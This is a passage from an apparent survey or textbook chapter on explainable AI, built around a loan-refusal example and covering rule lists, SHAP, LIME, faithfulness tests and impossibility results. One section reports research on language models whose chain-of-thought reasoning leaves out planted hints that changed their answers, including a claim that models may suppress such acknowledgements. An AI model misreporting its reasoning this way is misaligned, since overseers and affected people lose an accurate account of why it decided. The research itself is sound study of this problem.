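Even with meaningful features, a model can grow too large to follow. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions, which allows up to 64 end points, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Long rule lists have a similar problem, because explaining why a person matched line 200 includes explaining that they failed the conditions on the 199 lines above it.

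Rudin answers that a long model can still give short reasons if any one of its rules is enough for a refusal. The loan model can be written as two such rules: refuse if there is no steady income, and refuse if there is neither a clean record nor a home. Ana needs to see only the first rule. The applicant with an income and nothing else needs only the second, which leaves out the irrelevant income that the four-line list included. With hundreds of such rules, each customer could still get a one-line reason, but an auditor looking for discrimination would have to read them all.

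Another option is to use a readable model for only some decisions. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that decide the cases they handle well and defer the rest, and finds no evidence that they do better or worse than rule lists that work the same way. A lender could use a published rule to refuse everyone without a steady income and send the other applicants to an opaque model. Ana would get an exact reason for her refusal, but Ben's approval would still need one of the other explanation methods.

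## Explaining a prediction in ordinary language

If the lender used a rule list, Ana could read the reason for her refusal in its first line. With an opaque model, she would more likely get a letter saying, "We refused your application because you have no steady income." Anyone can read that, and if Ana wonders whether owning a home would have helped, she can ask. A loan officer or a chatbot can answer without going through the rest of the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists these advantages of explanations from language models: they are accessible and expressive, and users can question them.

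A sentence can also express more than a score. "Your clean record did not help this time, but you would need it or a home if you found a job" describes how features interact, which Ana's SHAP score of +1/12 for her record does not show. A sentence can refer to something that no single input represents, such as the sepia tone of a whole photo, which LIME's image patches missed.

These advantages hold whether or not the reason is true. The sentence in Ana's letter could come from a language model that put SHAP values into words, a model that learned to imitate reasons written by people, or a language model that explained its own decision. Errors enter at a different point in each case.

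### Testing a stated reason

The reason "We refused you because you do not own a home" is plausible, but the lender can show that it is false by adding a home to Ana's application and seeing that the model still rejects it.

This test can also reject a good reason. Lacking an income is enough for the model to refuse an applicant, but if she has none of the three advantages, the model would still refuse her after she gained an income. The lender should therefore also check whether the stated fact is sufficient, by keeping it fixed and varying everything else. Ana's lack of a home fails that check too, because Ben has no home either and the model approves him.

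Researchers can test explanations of a language model's behaviour in the same way. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. A full investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

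### Putting SHAP values into words

A lender can keep its opaque model and its SHAP scores, and use a language model only to put the explanation into words. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) did this with GPT-4 for SHAP values and counterfactuals, using a rejected loan application as an example. The language model has no access to the inner workings of the lender's model. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), it gets a table of each feature's SHAP value, its value for that person and its average value, along with the predicted probability and rules about format and content. It writes a draft, then revises it after feedback on faithfulness and coherence. *Explingo* (2024) also supplies a few sample explanations so that the language model can match the user's preferred style.

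The text repeats any misleading SHAP scores, such as the −1/24 for Ana's lack of a home. The language model can also make copying mistakes, such as reversing a sign. A program can catch these mistakes by comparing the text with the table.

Invented background is harder to catch. "You do not own a home, so we would have no security if you missed payments" adds a motive that appears nowhere in the loan model. *How good is my story?* (2024) recognises that nobody can check such additions against the SHAP values, and explores perplexity as an alternative. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so it tests plausibility at best. A sentence about collateral is unsurprising in a loan letter even if it is false.

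### Learning from reasons that people wrote

Before chatbots, researchers trained models on explanations written by people. The best-known collection is e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues released in 2018. It contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), crowd workers highlighted the words that explained the correct label and used those words to write an explanation. A model trained on these examples learns to produce both a label and an explanation.

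The crowd workers could explain why a label was correct but not why a model would choose it, so the training data contain no explanations of a model's choices. A model can do well by writing what a person would have written, however it reached its label. For example, a model trained on loan officers' old letters might learn to mention collateral simply because the letters often did.

Comparing generated explanations with human ones only measures how closely the model imitates people, so it does not solve this problem. It is also laborious. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that e-SNLI's explanations vary too much in wording for reliable automatic scoring, so researchers usually check 50 to 100 by hand.

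Early tests found many failures. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) searched for inputs that would make one e-SNLI model contradict itself. Starting from 9,824 test examples, it found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words that changed a model's answer and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. One example paired a description of a man in a black suit with "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

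They found such omissions in 31% to 37% of the e-SNLI test cases, depending on how they set up the model, and in up to 59% of the cases in a set of commonsense questions. They deliberately searched for words that would change the answer and checked only whether the explanation mentioned them, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness.

Their other test turned an explanation into a new input. One model had answered "neither" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a pair, the same model answered that the first implied the second, which contradicted its earlier explanation.

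### When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the lender gives Ana's file to a general-purpose language model and lets it decide. The model can write its reasons after the answer, or it can reason step by step first, which researchers call a chain of thought. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first.

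An explanation can be unfaithful whether the model writes it before or after its answer. Reasons written after a refusal may just be the usual justifications for refusing someone. A chain of thought may contain reasons for an answer that something else in the prompt had already made likely, and leave out that real influence.

Researchers use hint tests to detect this kind of omission. They ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using hints such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The hints influenced models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

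Chen and colleagues extended the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They used six types of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

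Those models are now old. Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, in 41,832 runs on 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted them better than size did. The rates also varied by type of hint. The models acknowledged a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but only 35.5% when the hint presented an answer as the model's own earlier one.

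Young also searched for keywords and found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but short answers may also leave out most of what the reasoning contains. Either way, a customer who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

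Hint tests still seem useful, although Mayne and colleagues argue that they are becoming less so because newer models rarely follow misleading hints. More recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still switch to some wrong answers that a hint suggests, and GPT-5.6 rarely mentions the hint when it does. The developers show only a summary of these models' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hint was missing from the reasoning itself or just from the summary.

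### Predicting answers to related questions

Hint tests check for one omission that the researcher has planted. Prediction tests instead measure how much an explanation helps someone to anticipate the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}.$$

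A gain of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative number means it misled the reader.

Six types of applicant differ from Ana in one or two answers, and the loan model approves two of them. Suppose a reader with no explanation expects all six to get the same decision as Ana, and a reader with a one-fact explanation expects the model to approve anyone without the problem it mentions.

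| Reason given to Ana | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | – |
| You do not own a home | 3 of 6 | −1/2 |
| You have no steady income | 5 of 6 | 1/2 |
| You have no steady income, and would also need a clean record or a home | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The false reason is worse than no explanation. The short true reason leads to one mistake, about an applicant who has an income but neither a clean record nor a home.

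Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models this way, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked yes/no questions about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar real record that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

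Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes change their answers at random, which no explanation can help anyone predict. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and the researchers estimated that even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have produced a gain of only 77.8%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. On average, explanations helped least with moral dilemmas of this kind (a gain of 6.0%) and most with diagnosing diabetes (42.8%).

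The results also depend on the follow-up questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations improved predictions by both people and language models, but the size of the improvement varied with how the researchers had altered the original question. A weaker predictor gained about twice as much accuracy as a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

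A prediction test can compare a model's own reasons with attributions that another system puts into words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model predicted how three small models would answer a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the accuracy of these predictions.

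| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word or phrase, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's reasons, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

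The fluent rewriting helped far less than a plain template that quoted the key sentence. Reasoning before the answer helped most, but much of that help came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 18.2 points on average even when the task was to predict the other models' answers. In Hong and Roth's other study, which used yes/no questions, reasoning before the answer helped only about as much as reasons given afterwards.

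### Does a model have special knowledge of itself?

People can often report things about their own thinking that an observer would miss. Mayne and colleagues tested whether language models can too, by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families tested, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with the model's own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models may therefore have some self-knowledge, but roughly 90% of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

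Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The results of the two studies may not conflict, because the studies used models of very different sizes and writing explanations is a different task from making yes/no predictions.

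A model can also explain itself with a counterfactual, by editing the input so that its answer changes. Researchers can easily check the explanation by submitting the edited text to the model. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

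Asking a model to identify its key reasons before making the edit led to smaller edits that overlapped more with words people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the model's answer. The explanations became more plausible but less faithful. The benefit of using larger models may also level off, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models they tested.

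### Unreliable reports or incomplete ones

Pessimists can point out that hint tests catch the failures that matter most. Suppose Ana's file contains a manager's note recommending refusal, and a language model refuses her, citing her lack of income. If it would have approved her without the note, the explanation has misled her, even though she has no income. A reader cannot detect this from the explanation alone.

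Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. A network's calculation is spread over a huge number of operations, and a few sentences can describe only part of it. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

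Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B would mention it was close to 90%. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference. They take the first result as evidence that single explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each sample had just a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would still have an 81% chance of at least one mention, and Ana would get only one letter.

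The dots test is also compatible with the pessimists' view, because reasoning can affect an answer even when it supports whatever the professor suggested. Zaman and Srivastava show that a hint can act through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The reasoning is then part of the cause, but a reader still can't see that it started with the hint.

Much of the disagreement is about what people need from an explanation. A developer who wants to know roughly how a model treats similar cases can learn something from its stated reasons, as the prediction tests show. An auditor looking for a hidden influence cannot rely on those reasons, because they may omit it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes average cases, which may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee. Their tests also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

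### What training has improved

Prediction tests can be used for training as well as measurement. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behaviour. A model could score well by stating that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb", provided it does. That would be a poor policy, but users would know where it was likely to go wrong.

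In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's reasoning when it let another language model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When the reasoning failed this test, they had the model rewrite it and trained on the successful versions. For questions with hints, they scored how well a reader could tell from the reasoning whether the hint had mattered, penalizing both missed influences and false alarms. Training raised this score by 35 points out of 100. Models still followed hints after training, since the aim was only to make their reasoning show when they did.

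The improvement was mostly limited to questions with planted hints that argued for an answer. On general questions without planted hints, predictions became only 2 percentage points more accurate, and the training did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they improved more with it.

Karvonen and colleagues got broader results by training on naturally occurring behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source and hint tests not used in training. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations. But anyone who can edit the prompt can run the edited version and see whether the behaviour changes,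 so these predictions are less useful than a good explanation would be.

Training the same models to write explanations raised the larger model's accuracy at identifying when a hint had determined its answer from 59% to 68%, but did not improve the smaller model's. On other behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and those claims were often wrong.

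## Whether explanations match what the model computes

Anyone can check an explanation of Ana's refusal against the eight rows of the loan table. Real models have no such table, and the true reasons for their predictions are usually unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to a model, we wouldn't need a method to estimate it.

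Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI* that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model from how plausible or absurd it seems. They found 362 publications with automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Some tests can only expose failures. For example, randomising a network's weights can expose heat maps that ignore the model. The tests below are meant to measure how faithful an explanation is.

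### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features in an explanation's ranked order, most important first, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

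Take the loan applicant who has all three advantages, and remove a feature by changing it to "no".

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Income, record, home | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Record, home, income | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The ranking that starts with income scores best on both tests, as it should. But neither test can distinguish good explanations of Ana's refusal from bad ones when removing a feature means changing it to "no". The model still refuses her whichever features change, so every ranking gets the same score, including one that starts with her lack of a home. If removing a feature means changing it to "yes", the rankings that start with income score best. So the tests need a reference, just as the attributions do.

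Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of reference can change which method scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose a score gives one point for each £10,000 of income and three points for each year in a job, and an applicant earns £50,000 and has been in the job for one year. Setting a feature to zero lowers the score by its weight times its value, which is five points for income and three for time in the job. Adding equal amounts of random noise to both inputs changes the score in proportion to the weights alone, so time in the job matters three times as much as income. A test that uses zeros therefore favours gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, while a test that uses noise favours plain gradients.

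Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a standard image network. The deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the missing pixels. The insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike those the network had trained on. Insertion may therefore mostly reward maps that quickly make a picture look normal again. None of the usual replacements removed information well while keeping the pictures natural. Picard and colleagues propose making a replacement image for each network that its later layers barely respond to, and report that this balances the two goals better.

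The two tests can also give conflicting results. Bodria and colleagues ran both on 100 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. These are some of their results from 2023.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 | 21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 0.019 | 5 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 | 50 |
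| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.28 | 0.014 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.139 | 0.25 |

RISE came first on insertion but third of these five on deletion, while LRP came first on deletion but fourth on insertion. The RISE paper also introduced these tests, and RISE calculates its scores by hiding parts of the picture, much as the tests do, which may explain some of its lead on insertion. The hardware is old, so the ratios between the running times are more informative than the times in seconds.

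*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises explanations directly for the insertion and deletion scores. It tests them with two replacements for the removed parts of the input, because the scores are sensitive to the choice of replacement. An explanation optimised for these scores is bound to do well on them, so a high score is weak evidence of anything else.

### Retraining the model after removing features

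A network may fail on a photo with most of its pixels removed because the information it needed is gone, or because the photo is unlike the photos it was trained on. To separate these causes, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with an average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but the same type of network trained from scratch on the altered photos reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the photos were unfamiliar.

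The ROAR test (RemOve And Retrain) replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test photo, trains a new network on the altered photos, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are replaced. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better. The study that introduced ROAR required 540 altered datasets and five networks trained from scratch for each method and level of removal.

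ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the explanation describes. The lender's model from the earlier example approves everyone with a steady income and ignores the work email field, although applicants always have both or neither. If we remove income and retrain, the new model can use the email field instead with no loss of accuracy. We would conclude from ROAR that income hardly mattered, when the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features at several levels, so that accuracy falls sharply once the last duplicate is removed. This shows that some features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

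*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another weakness, a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps, which also affects a related test called ROAD.

### Data and models with known answers

Researchers can test explanations on artificial data, where they know which features matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) made three types of artificial dataset with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the outcome. The outcome depended on weighted sums in the first type, on curves and a few combinations of features in the second, and mainly on products of two features in the third. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five attribution methods with the known answers, using only cases the network predicted correctly. One was Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, which is gradient × input with a filter that keeps the directions in which the model's output varies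 most across the training data.

The table shows how well each method's ranking of the features agreed with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Weighted sums | Curves | Products | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |
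| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 14–15 |

LIME did almost as well as the best method on weighted sums, which suit its linear surrogate, but did worst on the other two. On products, it gave 63% of its total attribution to features that had no effect on the outcome, compared with 50% for SHAP and 40% for AGOP-IxG.

No method led on every measure. LIME was slightly better than AGOP-IxG at picking out the most important features for weighted sums, and SHAP was ahead of AGOP-IxG by 0.001 for curves. Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, where the five methods scored within about 2.5% of each other. Integrated Gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last on income data, while LIME came first and AGOP-IxG third on credit card defaults.

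The known answers describe the data, and a network can fit the data in some other way. On the two harder tasks, Katakam's networks got every training example right even though random noise had changed some of the labels, so they had memorised the noise, perhaps using features that should not matter. An explanation that credits those features could be faithful to the network, and a filter that removes them could raise the score while making the explanation less faithful. The answer key for these two tasks also came from applying gradient × input to the true formula, which favours similar methods.

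Testing an explanation method on a transparent model avoids the first problem because we can read the correct explanation from the model itself. LIME passed a test of this kind on simple text classifiers, but it may still fail on a large network.

### Shifting one feature at a time

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) test explanations without needing to know the correct ones. They shift each feature by the same amount and check whether the features with higher SHAP or LIME scores change the prediction more. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on red wine quality, then kept the 16 housing models and 27 wine models with an error within 15% of the best.

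| | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Cases where the top feature had no more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Cases where the top two scores were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods did better than random scores, which would have a correlation of about zero. But both were much less faithful on the wine data, which Spieker and colleagues put down to its 11 correlated chemical features. A lender therefore could not assume that a method that did well on house prices would do well on its own records. Between 26% and 33% of the features with scores near zero still had a noticeable effect on the prediction or its explanation, so a score near zero did not reliably show that a feature was irrelevant.

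Some of these failures may occur because the test and the method measure different things. If a lender's score stops rising at an income of £20,000, an applicant who earns £50,000 can have a large and correct SHAP value for income, although a small raise would not change her score. SHAP compares her with other applicants, whereas the test measures the effect of small changes to her present income.

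### The impossibility theorem

People use attributions to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

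To see why, suppose a model scores applicants using only their income. Incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and we want to explain the score of someone who earns £50,000.

| How the model's score depends on income | Her score | Average score | SHAP value | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | score rises |
| Falls steadily from 1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | score falls |
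| Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| Rises to 0.6 at £60,000, then stays flat | 0.5 | 0.42 | +0.08 | score rises |

The first three models have the same SHAP value but each respond differently to a raise. The first and last give identical outputs for incomes up to £60,000 but have different SHAP values, because a SHAP value also depends on the model's outputs for people who earn far more than she does. Integrated Gradients, averaged over the same incomes, would give the same four values.

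The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the reference data. This is Shapley's efficiency rule.
- Linearity: if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

It also applies only under three conditions. The features must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values, so it does not apply to the yes/no loan model. The reference data must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range, as ordinary neural networks can.

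Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of model apart, such as those whose score rises with income near the applicant and those whose score falls. The user may apply any rule based on the attribution. Its sensitivity is the lowest rate at which it recognises a model of the first kind, and its specificity is the lowest rate for the second kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

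If the rule recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, there is a falling model that it mistakes for a rising one at least 80% of the time. A coin biased to answer "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well. The proof alters one model of each kind outside the relevant range until their attributions match.

This result describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ chosen at random. Under their conditions, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether attributions could show if a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost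 every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The theorem does not show that SHAP values are wrong; the applicant's score in the last row of the table is indeed 0.08 above average. It also does not rule out reliable answers about linear models, or using gradients to predict the effect of very small changes.

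A user can also query the model directly. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 0.01, and assume that the output never changes faster than the feature does. Five random queries then have a 92% chance of finding such an effect, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. For ten features that change together, a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 queries.

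### When a local explanation is informative

The theorem covers only some attribution methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about other families of methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* In their framework, the user starts with some background knowledge, for example that the model is a decision tree, and then sees one prediction. An explanation of that prediction is informative if it narrows down the possible predictions for other inputs.

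Gradients and counterfactuals are provably uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and so are SHAP values and anchors if it could be any decision tree. Suppose an applicant learns that she would have got a loan with an income of £45,000. A sufficiently irregular model could still refuse her at £45,100. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't determine the decision for any other particular applicant, since a deep enough tree could make that person one of the exceptions. These results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

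The same explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple. SHAP values and anchors are informative for shallow trees, gradients for functions with limited slope and curvature, and counterfactuals for functions with limited slope. If the applicant knew that £45,000 would put her score 0.05 above the threshold, and that a £1,000 change never moves the score by more than 0.01, she could be sure of approval at any amount between £40,000 and £50,000. Günther and colleagues suggest including this kind of information with the explanation.

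Their standard is strict because it allows for any model in the family, however irregular. Engineers who limit the depth of their trees have already ruled out the most irregular models, and they can use even an explanation that proves nothing to decide where to look for a bug. An applicant usually has no such knowledge of the model and no way to test it.

### SHAP scores for a language model's internal features

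Researchers can also intervene inside a network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network.

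The researchers calculated SHAP values for the probes and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased each of 116 features in turn inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

| | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the size of SHAP scores and the size of effects | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Correlation between signed SHAP scores and signed effects | −0.054 | −0.157 |

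SHAP scores were a weak guide to which features mattered. Their signs did not predict the direction of the effect, as neither correlation in the second row was significantly different from zero. The correlations in the first row are also fragile, because none held up across repeated random samples of 20 features after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averages did, but still weakly.

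SHAP may not be the cause of the mismatch, because its scores explain the probes, while the effects come from the language model. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, so the mismatch must arise partly because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. An explanation of a probe therefore may not explain the whole model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional phrase to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. SHAP was much better at detecting something present than something missing, which is a concern for refusals like Ana's that rest on something the applicant lacks.

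### Which explanations the tests can compare

Deletion, insertion and ROAR need a ranking of features, so they can compare attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP, LRP and Integrated Gradients. The methods being compared should still score the same units. Bodria and colleagues suspect that adding and removing single pixels favours methods that score pixels over those that score whole patches.

Other types of explanation need different tests: precision and coverage for rules, resubmission to the model for counterfactuals, and prediction tests for explanations in words. The resulting scores can't be compared directly, such as an anchor's 97% precision and a heat map's deletion score of 0.02.

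Bodria and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE, which takes its rules from a small decision tree fitted near the case being explained, on tabular data. They measured fidelity, which is how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. SHAP had the lowest fidelity for all three models trained on census data, and Anchors had the lowest for all three trained on German credit data. But SHAP has no surrogate whose predictions could be compared with the model's, so they trained an extra classifier on the sums of its scores. SHAP's low fidelity may reflect that classifier as much as the scores.

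High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good ranking of features either. On census data, LIME's surrogates had a fidelity of 0.977 to a boosted-tree model. On a separate measure of whether removing the top-ranked features changed the prediction most, LIME scored only 0.03, compared with 0.36 for SHAP. Both scores varied widely among the 50 people tested.

Running times are easier to compare across families. On the same census data, LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per explanation, Anchors 2 to 5 seconds and LORE 15 to 50 seconds. Versions of SHAP built for specific model types took about 0.001 seconds for a linear model and 0.2 seconds for boosted trees. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version, took 3 seconds on another boosted-tree model.

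## Why methods disagree and how to choose between their answers

A data scientist who runs LIME and SHAP on the same loan refusal may get two different main reasons for it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. The interviewees minded when methods picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not mind differences in the scores themselves, and all but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable anyway.

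Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal. One gives income −0.4, debt −0.3 and age +0.1, and the other gives income −2.1, debt −0.5 and age −0.9.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both methods list | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Those in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 2/3 |
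| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | How closely the rankings match, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
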